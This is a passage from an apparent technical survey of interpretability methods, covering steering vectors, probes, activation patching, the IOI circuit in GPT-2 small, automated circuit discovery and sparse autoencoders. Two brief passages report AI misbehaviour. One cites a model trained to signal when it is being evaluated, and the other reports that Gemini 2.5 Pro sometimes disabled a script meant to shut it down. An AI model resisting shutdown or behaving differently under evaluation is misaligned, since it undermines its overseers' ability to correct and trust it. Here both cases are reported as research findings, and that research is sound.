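The Sonnet 4.5 researchers had to try each direction to learn what it did. In the May 2026 edition of *Circuits Updates*, Goel, Kauvar and Turner describe a way to make better guesses about a direction's effect. They asked a model for the colour of grass and found two features, A and B, that both responded to green things and promoted words for green. Suppressing B changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", while suppressing A left it unchanged.

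Features A and B differ in which later features they connect to. Feature A connects to features for writing colour codes, and feature B connects to features for naming colours, including one for saying "green". The researchers ranked these connections by weight, adjusted for how often the features are active together. If A concerns colour codes, suppressing it should affect the model's answer to a question about a code. When the researchers suppressed A, the model's code for green changed from 00FF00 to 0000FF, which is blue.

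They then built ten groups of three to five similar-looking features, of which only one steered the answer, and asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the candidates. A score of 0 means that the right feature always came first, and random ranking gives 0.5. Opus scored 0.457 when it saw only the texts that most activate each feature. Adding the downstream connections improved this to 0.381, and adding the words each feature promotes brought it to 0.355. In a group of five, the total improvement moves the right feature from an average rank of about 2.8 to 2.4. This is a modest gain on ten groups, and the researchers present it as preliminary. Still, an improvement makes sense, because a direction can affect the output only through the parts of the model that read it, and the texts that activate it don't show which parts those are.

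### Prompting and fine-tuning as competitors

Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, compared 23 methods for making Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters express a concept. A language model scored each response from 0 to 2 for the concept, for relevance to the instruction and for fluency. These are some of the results for the smaller model, relative to no intervention:

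| Method | Concept gained | Relevance lost | Fluency lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt written by another model | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| Full fine-tuning (13 concepts instead of 50) | 1.17 | 0.68 | 0.10 |
| A-PSR, a trained vector whose strength varies by token | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 |
| Difference of means | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 |

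The best trained vectors made the model express the concept more strongly than the prompt did, but every steering method that achieved this had more side effects overall. Difference of means did poorly on both concept expression and side effects, and it reduced fluency over twice as much when the prompts were in other languages. Its main advantage was that it needed only a few examples to reach most of its full effect. The direction from a linear probe did worse still, improving the combined score by less than 0.1. The overall comparison weights eleven kinds of side effect equally, and both models are small, so the ranking might differ with other weights or larger models.

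*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) supports the same conclusion. It trained a model to produce a marker during evaluations. A line in the system prompt saying that the scenario was not an evaluation reduced the marker's rate to close to zero on every dataset, and none of the steering vectors reduced it as much.

So anyone who only wants to change a model's behaviour should usually start with a prompt. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommends trying prompting, steering and probes before anything more elaborate, and describes a case where prompting was enough. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would shut it down. Its written reasoning suggested that it was confused about which instruction took priority, and it always complied once the prompt said that shutdown did. Steering is more useful for fine control over the strength of a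 change, or for testing whether a particular internal direction has any effect.

### Why they scale, and what they leave out

These methods work on large models because their cost hardly depends on how complicated the model is. Each labelled example takes one forward pass. For a model of width 4,096, saving one activation for each of 2,000 examples takes about 16 MB, a tiny fraction of what training an SAE requires. The probe itself has 4,097 parameters, and steering costs one vector addition per edited position. A probe can even outlast the model it came from. In the study of harmful requests, probes trained on base models did about as well on later versions of those models, although training had rotated the relevant direction by up to 35 degrees. (Directions 35 degrees apart still have a cosine similarity of 0.82.)

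Probes and steering vectors take relatively little work because the researcher doesn't trace most of the model's computation. In the example with Mary and John, a probe might find a direction that encodes which name occurs twice, and reversing it might make the model answer "John". The researcher would then know one variable and roughly which layers contain it, but not which heads detected the repetition or how later heads use that information to pick the other name. Two models could get the same probe score and respond the same way to steering even if one compared every pair of names and the other kept a running count.

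## Locating the components that matter by patching activations

To find out which attention heads detect a repeated name and which ones use that information, researchers alter one component at a time and measure how the output changes. They either remove the component's contribution, which is called ablation, or replace it with the component's value on another prompt, which is called activation patching.

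### Removing a component

A researcher ablates a head by running the model on the same prompt twice, the second time with a hook that overwrites the head's output with an uninformative value. The drop in the logit difference from the first run to the second, averaged over many prompts, measures how much the model depends on the head.

Zero is the simplest replacement but often a bad one, because later components may rely on a head's usual output even where it carries no information about the task. Suppose a head writes 11 for one name and 9 for the other, and a later neuron computes ReLU(x − 8), so it normally outputs 3 or 1. Replacing the head's output with its average, 10, makes the neuron output 2, which removes only the distinction between the names. Replacing it with 0 makes the neuron output 0, a value it never has on these prompts, and this disrupts every component that reads from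 the neuron. *reward-lens* (2026), which introduces a library for studying models that score answers, treats zero ablation as out-of-distribution by construction. An average is safer, but it may also be a value that no real prompt produces. Activation patching avoids this by taking the replacement from an actual run.

### Copying an activation from one run to another

Activation patching needs a clean prompt, on which the model shows the behaviour, and a corrupted prompt, on which it doesn't.

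1. Run the clean prompt and save the activations.
2. Run the corrupted prompt and record the logit difference between the same two answers.
3. Run the corrupted prompt again, overwriting one component's activation with its saved clean value.
4. Measure how much of the logit difference returns, and repeat for every other component.

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, normalise the result:

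recovery = (LD_patched − LD_corrupted) / (LD_clean − LD_corrupted)

If the logit difference is 3 on the clean prompt, −3 on the corrupted prompt and 1.5 after patching, the recovery is (1.5 + 3) / (3 + 3) = 0.75. A recovery of 0 means the patch had no effect, and 1 means it fully restored the behaviour. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that recovery can fall outside this range, since a patch can overshoot or push the model the wrong way.

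This procedure is called denoising. Noising goes in the other direction, inserting a corrupted activation into a clean run. Denoising tests whether a component's clean value is sufficient to restore the behaviour, and noising tests whether the model needs that value to maintain it. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, show with two hypothetical components, A and B, why the answers can differ:

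| How the behaviour depends on A and B | Restore only A in the corrupted run | Corrupt only A in the clean run |
|---|---|---|
| It needs both | No change | Behaviour lost |
| Either is enough | Behaviour restored | No change |

A component can also pass the sufficiency test because of what earlier components computed. Suppose a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" using a head that copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace" and a neuron there that detects the combination. Restoring the neuron alone brings back the answer, because its clean value already includes the head's contribution. Restoring the head alone does nothing if the corrupted prompt also lacks "Peace", although noising would find both components.

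Patching finds only components that respond to the difference between the two prompts. It also takes one run per component and prompt. For a model with 32 layers of 32 heads, testing every head at every position of a 1,000-token prompt would take about a million runs. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) reduces the number of runs by patching only every fifth layer and the second-to-last one. Gradient methods can estimate all the effects from a few runs.

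### The circuit for indirect object identification

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) used these methods to explain how GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 attention heads, completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Over 100,000 such prompts, the logit for the right name was on average 3.56 higher than the logit for the repeated name, and it was the higher of the two 99.3% of the time. The corrupted prompts used the same templates with three unrelated names, such as Alice, Bob and Carol, so that no name occurred twice.

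The researchers worked backwards from the output. Ordinary patching was not precise enough for this, because a head can affect the output through other heads. They therefore introduced path patching, which tests a single connection from a sender to a receiver:

1. Run the original prompt and the three-name prompt, and save the activations of both.
2. Run the original prompt again with the sender's output from the three-name prompt. Hold every other head at its original value, but recompute the MLPs and the normalisation. Save the input that the receiver would get.
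3. Run the original prompt once more, replacing only the receiver's input with the saved one and computing everything after it normally.

Holding the other heads fixed blocks every route that passes through them. The receiver can be the final residual stream or just the queries, keys or values of particular heads.

With the final residual stream as the receiver, heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (layer.head, both counted from zero) raised the logit difference most. On average, they gave 59% of their attention to the right name. Wang and colleagues called them name movers and tested whether they copy names in general by applying each head's OV matrix to name tokens. The input name was among the top five output tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

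They then asked which heads influence the name movers' queries, which heads influence those heads' values, and so on. The resulting circuit has 26 heads.

| Class | Number | Where it acts and attends | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2 | From "went" to the first "John" | Records that "went" follows "John" |
| Duplicate-token | 3 | From the second "John" to the first | Signals the repetition and its position |
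| Induction | 4 | From the second "John" to "went" | Gives the same signal by another route |
| S-inhibition (S for subject) | 4 | From "to" to the second "John" | Turns the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | 3 | From "to" to "Mary" | Raises the logit of "Mary" |
| Negative name mover | 2 | From "to" to "Mary" | Lowers the logit of "Mary" |
| Backup name mover | 8 | From "to" to one or both names | Compensates if the name movers fail |

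The S-inhibition heads could pass on the name to avoid, its position, or both. To test the two signals separately, Wang and colleagues replaced the heads' outputs with outputs from prompts in which one or both signals pointed to the wrong name. Reversing the name signal lowered the logit difference from 3.55 to 1.77, reversing the position signal lowered it to −0.99, and reversing both lowered it to −3.16. So the model relies on both signals, but more on position.

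The circuit contains no MLPs. The model remained fairly good at the task after the removal of any single MLP except the first, but removing all the later ones together made it unable to perform the task. Wang and colleagues left the MLPs running throughout, so their account covers how the attention heads move information but not whatever the MLPs contribute.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

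Let M be the full model, C the circuit, and F(X) the average logit difference when only the heads in X work normally and every other head outputs its average over three-name prompts. Wang and colleagues proposed three tests.

Faithfulness requires |F(M) − F(C)| to be small. The gap was 0.46, so the circuit kept 87% of the model's logit difference.

Completeness requires the circuit and the model to perform similarly when the same heads are removed from both, so |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| should be small for every set of heads K within the circuit. A circuit that contains only one of two parallel mechanisms fails this test, because removing that mechanism disables the circuit, but the model can still use the other one.

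Minimality requires that for every head v in the circuit C, there is at least one set of heads K such that removing v after removing K changes the result substantially. That is, |F(C∖(K ∪ {v})) − F(C∖K)| should be large.

The circuit did not pass all three tests. There are about 67 million subsets of 26 heads, so Wang and colleagues could try only some. Random subsets and whole classes of heads gave small completeness gaps, but when they searched for bad cases, they found subsets with gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's normal logit difference. Every head passed the minimality test, though some had an effect of only about 1% of the normal logit difference.

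Faithfulness was also a poor way to choose between circuits. A simpler circuit, without any backup or negative name movers, had a gap of only 0.1, so it was closer to the full model than the 26-head circuit. Heimersheim and Nanda describe the problem more generally, explaining that leaving out heads that hurt performance can offset leaving out heads that help, so a circuit missing both can look excellent.

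Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to predict a mistake. If the model avoids whichever name occurs twice, repeating both names should cause errors. When they added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the last one, the model gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one on 23.4% of prompts, up from 0.7%. When the added sentence was about John instead, the share was 0.4%. This supports the account of duplicate detection, although they admit that someone could have thought of these prompts without knowing the circuit.

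### Self-repair and what later work revised

When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads changed their outputs and made up for nearly all of the loss. This effect, called self-repair, makes important components look unimportant. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, McGrath and colleagues found that later components made up for about 70% of what an ablated component contributed. At that rate, a head that adds 2.0 to the logit difference would seem to add only 0.6. One warning sign is that a head's direct contribution to the logits is much larger than the effect of removing it. Another is that removing several heads together has a much larger effect than the results of removing them separately suggest.

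Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, measured how much this affects the circuit. Putting the clean output of name mover 9.9 into a three-name run raised the logit difference by 2.58, more than for any other head. Corrupting the same head in a clean run lowered it by only 0.29, which put the head in 12th place. The gap between the two effects is an interaction:

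effect of noising = effect of denoising + interaction

For head 9.9 the interaction is about −2.28, because the head matters less when the rest of the model is working normally. The nine previous-token, duplicate-token and induction heads show the opposite pattern. Restoring any one of them in a three-name run has almost no effect, because their signal marks which position to avoid but the prompt contains no "Mary" for the name movers to copy. Corrupting them in a clean run hurts performance substantially, and all nine rank among the top 26 heads by that measure. A researcher who ran only one kind of patching would miss part of the circuit.

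How much the two rankings disagree depends on the prompts. With three-name prompts, the correlation between them was 0.51 in GPT-2 small and only 0.15 in GPT-2 medium. When the corrupted prompt just swapped the names, the correlation in GPT-2 small was 0.92. But noising with swapped names left all four induction heads out of the top 26, so the higher correlation doesn't make swapped names the better choice.

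The same study casts doubt on whether some of the eight backup heads are really backups. Wang and colleagues had singled out four of them as closely resembling name movers. Three of these four had about the same effect whether or not the name movers were working, so they look more like weaker name movers than backups. Some others fit the label better, such as head 10.2, whose effect grew from 0.05 to 0.31 once the name movers were gone. The effect of the negative name mover 10.7 changed much more, from −1.25 to +0.27, which suggests that much of the self-repair comes from a head that stops opposing the right answer.

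Heads outside the circuit also affect the output. Vaidvanathan and colleagues replaced heads' outputs with values from a matched three-name prompt instead of averages. Removing all the heads outside the circuit in this way lowered the logit difference by 1.44, three times the loss Wang and colleagues measured. Removing the 26 circuit heads lowered it by 4.75, but removing all 144 heads in the model lowered it by only 3.68. So once the circuit is removed, the remaining heads push the model towards the wrong name. Adding up effects measured one head at a time therefore doesn't give the effect of a set of heads.

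### How the corruption and the metric change the answer

Some researchers corrupt a prompt by adding random noise to the embeddings of its key words. This needs no second prompt, but it can put the model in states that never occur with ordinary text. Zhang and Nanda compared noise with swapping in another name. On clean prompts, the name movers put 58% of their attention on the right name. After a swap they attended just as strongly to the other name, as they should. After noise they put 26% on one name and 21% on the other. Restoring the S-inhibition heads recovered only 0.49 of the logit difference after noise, compared with 1.04 after a swap. With noise, one duplicate-token head appeared to hurt performance, although Wang and colleagues had found that it helps.

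The choice of corruption matters on other tasks too. When Zhang and Nanda looked for where GPT-2 XL recalls facts such as the city of the Eiffel Tower, corrupting the prompt with noise produced a clear peak in the effect of patching the early-to-middle MLP layers. The peak was two to five times lower when they replaced the landmark with another one. They don't conclude that the higher peak is false, and on some arithmetic tasks replacement gave the sharper result. But a claim about where a model stores facts is weak if it holds for only one kind of corruption.

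The results also depend on which word the researcher corrupts. Changing the second "John" revealed only one of the three name movers. Changing the two names in the opening clause revealed all three with almost every technique, because the activations then differed in exactly the information that the name movers copy.

Measuring a patch's effect by the probability of the right answer can hide heads that lower that answer. In Zhang and Nanda's corrupted runs, the average probability of the right name was only 0.03, so no patch could lower it by more than 0.03. They counted a negative effect as a detection only if it was below −0.027. The negative name mover 11.10 scored −0.022, so they missed it with probability, but the logit difference identified it easily. Recording both logits is still useful when measuring the logit difference, because a corrupted run usually favours the wrong answer strongly.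 A patch that merely damages the model may lower the wrong answer's logit and look like a recovery.

Patching several neighbouring layers together can exaggerate how localised a behaviour is. In GPT-2 XL, the peak effect of patching three, five or ten MLP layers at once was 1.4 to 1.75 times the sum of the layers' separate effects. Such a result measures the effect of the whole group and is weak evidence about the middle layer alone.

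### Patching along one direction

Replacing a whole activation replaces everything it represents. To locate a single feature, researchers patch along one direction v of length one:

h′ = h + (v · h_source − v · h) v

Distributed alignment search (Geiger and colleagues) learns a direction v in activation space such that patching along v changes the output in the intended way. Makelov, Lange and Nanda showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) that such a patch can succeed by activating a path the model doesn't normally use.

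Their simplest example is a network that turns an input x into three hidden values, (x, 0, x), and outputs twice the second value plus the third. Only the third value carries x to the output, because the first has no effect on the output and the second is always 0. Patching from input 5 into input 1 along v = (1, 1, 0)/√2 changes the hidden values from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The direction seems to carry x, but the patch left the third value unchanged and used variation in the first value to make the second nonzero.

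MLP layers have many directions that make this possible. In GPT-2 small, each layer's 3,072 neurons write to a residual stream of 768 dimensions, so changes to the neurons along at least 2,304 independent directions have no effect on the layer's output. Makelov and colleagues trained one direction in the neurons of the layer 8 MLP and another in the residual stream after that layer, both to carry the position of the repeated name. The table shows how much patching each direction reduced the logit difference. A reduction of more than 100% means that the model on average prefers the wrong name.

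| What they patched | MLP layer 8 | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The trained direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Only the part that can affect what comes next | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

For the residual stream, "what comes next" means the name movers' queries. In the MLP, patching the direction has a large effect, but patching the whole activation that contains it does not, and most of the effect depends on a part of the direction that the MLP's output weights ignore. The researchers found a more effective direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones, so the existence of such a direction is no evidence that the trained MLP carries the signal. The residual-stream direction passes the same checks, and the S-inhibition heads write to it. The position signal seems to lie largely along a single direction, which makes the original account of the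 circuit more precise.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object to calling this an illusion. They argue that activations naturally vary along directions that later weights ignore, so a genuine representation can include such directions. They apply the test to the third hidden value in the small network, which everyone agrees carries x. Patching this value from a run where x is 5 into a run where x is 1 gives an output of 5, but patching only the part of its direction that can affect the output gives 1.8, so the test wrongly rejects the value. This result depends on not rescaling that part to length one. With rescaling, which Makelov and colleagues' code includes, the patch gives 5, but it also gives 5 for the misleading direction. The test therefore can't distinguish the two in this network, where the output is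 a single number, but that doesn't undermine the comparison in GPT-2.

Wu and colleagues also point out that patching the MLP direction changed the model's answer in at most 4.2% of cases. They often see rates around 85% in their own work, so they regard this result as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that a circuit usually has several components carrying the same signal, and that three components with an effect this large would reliably change the answer. Either way, a researcher shouldn't conclude from the 46.7% that the MLP carries the position signal. Patching the whole layer takes one more run and would have exposed the problem.

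## Searching for circuits automatically

The researchers behind the IOI circuit chose each patching experiment by hand. A program could simply test everything, but that takes too many runs. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion combinations of neuron and token position in DeepMind's Chinchilla 70B on a prompt of 1,024 tokens. Connections add up quickly too. GPT-2 small has only 144 attention heads and 12 MLPs, but 32,491 edges, which are connections from one component's output to a later component's input. (A head's queries, keys and values count as three inputs.)

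### Removing edges one at a time

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, introduced ACDC, short for Automatic Circuit DisCovery. The user supplies clean prompts, corrupted prompts and a threshold τ. Starting from the whole model, the program visits components in order from the output back to the input, and does the following for every edge into each one:

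1. Replace what the sender contributes along that edge with its value on the corrupted prompt, leaving all earlier removals in place.
2. Measure how far the output probabilities are from the full model's. The measure is the KL divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical.
3. If the divergence has risen by less than τ, remove the edge for good. Otherwise put it back.

One test case was the prompt "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which GPT-2 small completes with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges, and all 68 belonged to a circuit that researchers had already found by hand.

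The order of the tests can change which circuit ACDC finds. Suppose either of two heads is enough to produce the answer. ACDC removes the one it tests first, because the other still works, and then has to keep the second. The finished circuit doesn't show that the first head does the same job. Conmy and colleagues also found that ACDC missed the negative name movers in the IOI circuit unless τ was very small, and missed them entirely when it used the logit difference instead of the KL divergence. On two tiny transformers built to run a known algorithm, ACDC did badly when it replaced activations with corrupted ones but recovered the circuit perfectly when it replaced them with zeros.

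ACDC is also slow, since it needs a forward pass for every edge it tests. It tests each edge only once, so the number of passes grows roughly with the square of the number of components, not exponentially as Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) say in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*. Even so, ACDC is too slow for a large model.

### Estimating every effect from one gradient

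Attribution patching, which Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, proposed as a fast way to generate hypotheses, replaces the patched runs with an estimate. If a is a component's activation and m is the metric, such as the logit difference, then

effect of corrupting the component ≈ (a_corrupted − a_clean) · ∂m/∂a

with the gradient taken in the clean run. If a head's output changes from (2, 1) to (0, 1) and the gradient is (0.5, 3), the estimated effect is −2 × 0.5 + 0 × 3 = −1.

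Attribution patching takes one forward pass on each of the two prompts to get the activations, and a single backward pass to get the gradients for all components. Activation patching takes a separate run for each component, so 1,000 components require 1,000 patched runs per pair of prompts. A backward pass takes about as much compute as two forward passes, so attribution patching reduces the compute about 250-fold. Nanda estimates a 30,000-fold saving for patching every head at every position of a 100-token prompt in GPT-2 XL.

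Edge attribution patching (EAP) uses the same three passes to score edges. An edge's score is the change in the sender's output times the gradient at the receiver's input. Because that input is the sum of the senders' outputs, the same gradient applies to every edge into the receiver.

Syed and colleagues compared EAP with ACDC on three tasks where people had already found circuits. EAP matched those circuits better on two of the tasks, even though its estimates were poor. In a small model that completes Python documentation, EAP scores explained only 27% of the variance in the true patching effects. A method can therefore pick roughly the right edges while getting the sizes of their effects wrong. The manually found circuits are not fully reliable, so a close match to them is limited evidence that a method works. Running ACDC on the edges that EAP had kept gave better results than EAP alone.

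### Where the linear estimate fails

The estimate assumes that the metric keeps changing at the same rate as at the clean activation. This works fairly well for the outputs of individual heads, but Nanda found that it works badly for the whole residual stream and for the first MLP in GPT-2 small, where a patch makes a large change.

Attribution patching also fails when a head already puts nearly all of its attention on one position. In an invented example, a head splits its attention between "Mary" and one other position, and the logit difference is 3 times the attention weight on "Mary". On the clean prompt the two scores are 8 and 0, so "Mary" gets a weight of 0.9997. Patching in the corrupted key lowers its score to −2 and its weight to 0.12, so the logit difference falls by 2.64. But at a score of 8, the weight w hardly responds to small changes. Its slope is w(1 − w), or about 0.0003,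 so the estimated change is only 3 × (−10) × 0.0003 ≈ −0.01, which makes the key look irrelevant.

*Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) addresses this with integrated gradients. Its method, EAP-IG, blends the token embeddings of the two prompts in several proportions, runs the model on each blend and averages the gradients. Five blends are usually enough. If we simplify the example by blending the score itself, the five points are 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8. The average slope at these points is 0.075, so the estimate becomes −2.25.

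For queries and keys, AtP*, the method of Kramár and colleagues, recomputes the attention weights exactly and uses the gradient only for what comes after them. In the example this gives 3 × (0.12 − 0.9997) ≈ −2.64, the true value. For all the queries and keys together, the correction takes less compute than two extra forward passes.

AtP* also corrects for effects that nearly cancel. Suppose a neuron raises the metric by 2.0 directly and lowers it by 1.8 through a later layer. If the gradient overstates the second effect by 11%, the estimated total is about 0 instead of 0.2. AtP* therefore repeats the backward pass once per layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer, and averages the absolute values of the estimates. When it blocks the layer responsible for the −1.8, the estimate rises to about 2.0, which makes the neuron easier to detect. Averaging over many prompts also reduces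 the problem, because the effects rarely cancel as closely on every prompt.

Even corrected estimates are best used as a ranking. Kramár and colleagues actually patch the top-ranked components, which exposes any that only looked important. Components that the ranking missed are harder to find, so the researchers patch random subsets of the remaining components and calculate a statistical upper bound on how large the missed effects could be. They tested this on models with up to 12 billion parameters.

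### Nodes, edges and circuit size

A circuit made of nodes contains whole components with all of their connections. A circuit made of edges can include a head's effect on one later head and leave out its effect on the others. This is more precise, but there are many more edges than nodes to search.

Researchers then use the scores to select a circuit of a chosen size. Hanna and colleagues aimed to keep 1–2% of the edges and at least 85% of the model's performance. Taking the edges with the highest positive scores gives a circuit that performs well but leaves out parts that work against the right answer. They therefore ranked edges by absolute score, to include both the parts that help and the parts that hinder.

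The top edges may not form a connected circuit. A head with no incoming edges among them receives only corrupted input, so Hanna and colleagues remove it. On a task where GPT-2 small must choose between verbs such as "is" and "are", this pruning removed every edge from EAP's circuits of 100 and 200 edges. EAP had scored the edge from the embeddings to the first MLP too low, and little else works without that edge. EAP-IG ranked it highly.

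Across six tasks, EAP-IG's circuits were at least as faithful as EAP's. But on IOI, measured by the logit difference, both methods' circuits levelled off at about 60% of the model's performance, while circuits based on real patching quickly passed 80%. EAP-IG seems to do better than EAP because it ranks the few most important edges more accurately, though its estimates were not consistently more accurate overall.

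Hanna and colleagues also show that a circuit can share many components with a known circuit and still perform poorly on that circuit's task. They found a node overlap of 0.58 between the circuit for naming a category, such as "gems" for diamonds, and the circuit for naming a capital's country. The category circuit recovered 61% of the model's performance on the country task, but the country circuit recovered only 20% on the category task.

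Another family of methods learns a mask, a number between 0 and 1 for each edge or component, by training it to preserve the output while keeping as few parts as possible. Unlike scoring each part separately, this takes combinations of parts into account. But training can find a circuit where there is none. In a control experiment, Conmy and colleagues reset a network's trained weights and could still fit a mask that replaced activations with zeros.

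### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) compared the methods on the same models and prompts. Its tasks are IOI, addition and subtraction of numbers with up to two digits, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and school science questions from the ARC test. The models are GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. The researchers also trained a fifth model to use a known circuit for IOI.

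The benchmark measures a circuit's faithfulness f on the same scale as recovery from a patch. A circuit scores 0 if its logit difference equals that of a fully corrupted run, and 1 if it equals that of the full model.

Each method produces circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the edges. CPR (integrated circuit performance ratio) is the area under the curve of f against size, and higher is better. CMD (integrated circuit-model distance) is the area between that curve and the line f = 1, and lower is better. A method with f = 0.6 for the smaller half of the sizes and f = 1.4 for the larger half would have a CPR of 1.0, the same as a perfect copy of the model, but a CMD of 0.4. CMD is therefore the better score if the goal is to explain what the model does.

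These are some of the CMD scores:

| Method | IOI, GPT-2 small | IOI, Llama | Arithmetic, Llama | Colours, Llama | ARC Easy, Llama | ARC Challenge, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| EAP-IG | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| Attribution patching on nodes | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

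EAP-IG did best on average over both scores, though plain EAP was close on CMD and slightly ahead on some tasks. Node circuits did much worse, at least partly because the benchmark counts each node as including all of its outgoing edges. Actually patching every edge was feasible only on small models, and the results were erratic. This method scored 0.02 for IOI on GPT-2 small but 0.49 on Qwen, and on the model with the known circuit it identified the right edges worse than random scores did. Mueller and colleagues had to use fewer examples for it, and it tests each edge separately, so it can misjudge the effect of removing many edges at once.

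Small circuits have little effect on the scores. Both areas use a linear scale for size, so circuits with up to 2% of the edges determine only about 2% of the total, while circuits with more than 20% determine four fifths of it. CMD can therefore be low even when the circuit is far too large for anyone to read.

In the autumn of 2025, three teams entered eight methods in a competition based on the benchmark. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) report the results in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*. One team averaged the scores of four methods and reached a CPR of 2.43 for IOI on GPT-2 small, compared with 1.85 for EAP-IG, but it submitted results only for the two smallest models. Another team resampled the prompts and discarded edges whose estimated effect kept changing sign. Its method matched or beat the best CMD scores on several tasks, but scored 0.45 on the colour questions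 with Llama, far worse than EAP's 0.09.

CPR values this far above 1 mean that the circuits favour the right answer much more strongly than the full model does. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) makes the same point about a newer method, MAttr, which it compares with its own method, JuntaLearner, on twelve combinations of model and task. JuntaLearner takes interactions between components into account. MAttr had the higher CPR, mostly because of this overshoot, but its average CMD was about 0.92, against 0.24 for JuntaLearner. Gradient methods have also improved. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) tests RelP, which takes gradients through a modified copy of the model, on five tasks with Llama. RelP had the best CMD on three tasks and the second best on the other two.

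### One circuit per prompt

These methods all average over a set of prompts, which assumes that the model handles every prompt the same way. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, trace a separate circuit for each prompt. Their method, ACC++, finds the signals that cause a head to attend from one token to another. It splits the head's QK matrix into pairs of directions and divides each earlier component's output along them. It then removes the pieces that contribute most, one at a time, until the attention weight falls below a threshold. The removed pieces are the signals. ACC++ repeats this for the heads that produced them, using a single forward pass and no corrupted prompt.

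On IOI, GPT-2 small's circuits fell into two groups, depending on whether the right answer was the first or second name in the sentence. Pythia-160M's circuits formed more groups, which followed the wording of the prompt. In GPT-2 small, name mover 9.9 is active in both groups but uses different information in each. In "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four heads mark "Kelly" with a signal that a language model described as "second item in a parallel pair". When the right answer is the first name, that signal is unavailable, and name mover 9.9 relies on more general signals about repetition and sentence structure.

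These results imply that a single circuit for a task can blend different mechanisms. If a head adds 2 to the logit difference for one name order and nothing for the other, its average effect of 1 is wrong for both. Datasets usually balance the two name orders, which produces this kind of average. Scoring each order separately before combining them would reveal the difference.

The evidence that the circuits differ is stronger than the explanation of how they differ. Only 63% of the signals in GPT-2 small, and 31% in Gemma-2 2B, got a description that fit better than chance. ACC++ also doesn't trace what caused an MLP to write a signal.

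### Turning the list into an explanation

A search returns a list of important parts, and other lists may also score well. For IOI, one entry might be the edge from head 8.6 to the queries of head 9.9, with a score. You can't tell from this entry that the edge steers head 9.9 away from "John", or that it carries the position of the repeated name as well as the name itself. Wang and colleagues learned such details by checking where each head attends, applying its OV matrix to names, and reversing one signal at a time.

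Conmy and colleagues state that ACDC automates only the patching. A person still has to choose the behaviour, the prompts, the metric and the units before the search, and afterwards propose and test an explanation of what each part does. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) describes this explanatory step as still largely human work, and introduces a benchmark for AI agents that attempt it. *S^3martCirc* (2026) tries to find roles during the search by grouping heads and neurons according to a numerical measure of their activations. The measure is the same for every task, so a person still has to work out what a particular group of heads does, such as detecting a repeated name.

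## Splitting activations into features with sparse autoencoders

A single attention head or MLP layer can do several jobs. Name mover head 9.9, for example, relies on different information depending on the order of the names. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) try to split activations into smaller pieces that each mean one thing. Unlike a probe, an SAE needs no labelled examples, so it can find concepts that nobody thought to look for.

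### Rewriting an activation as a short sum

An SAE has two parts. The encoder turns an activation h into a long list z of m numbers, and the decoder turns the list back into an approximation of h:

z = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = z_1 d_1 + z_2 d_2 + … + z_m d_m + b_dec

Each d_i is a direction of length one, and z_i is how strongly it is present. Researchers call these directions features too, in the hope that they match the ones the model uses. An SAE for a model of width 2,304 might have 32 times as many, or 73,728. Training minimises the average of

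‖h − ĥ‖² + λ (z_1 + z_2 + … + z_m)

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction, and the second rewards sparsity, meaning that only a few entries of z are above zero for any one activation.

Reconstruction accuracy alone isn't enough to identify a sensible set of features, because with more directions than dimensions, the same activation can be written exactly in many ways. In the toy model's pentagon of five features, the direction of feature 1 equals 1.62 times the sum of its two neighbours' directions. If only feature 1 is present, at value 1, the SAE can reconstruct the activation perfectly using either feature 1 at strength 1 or its two neighbours at 1.62 each. The penalty is λ for the first option and 3.24λ for the second.

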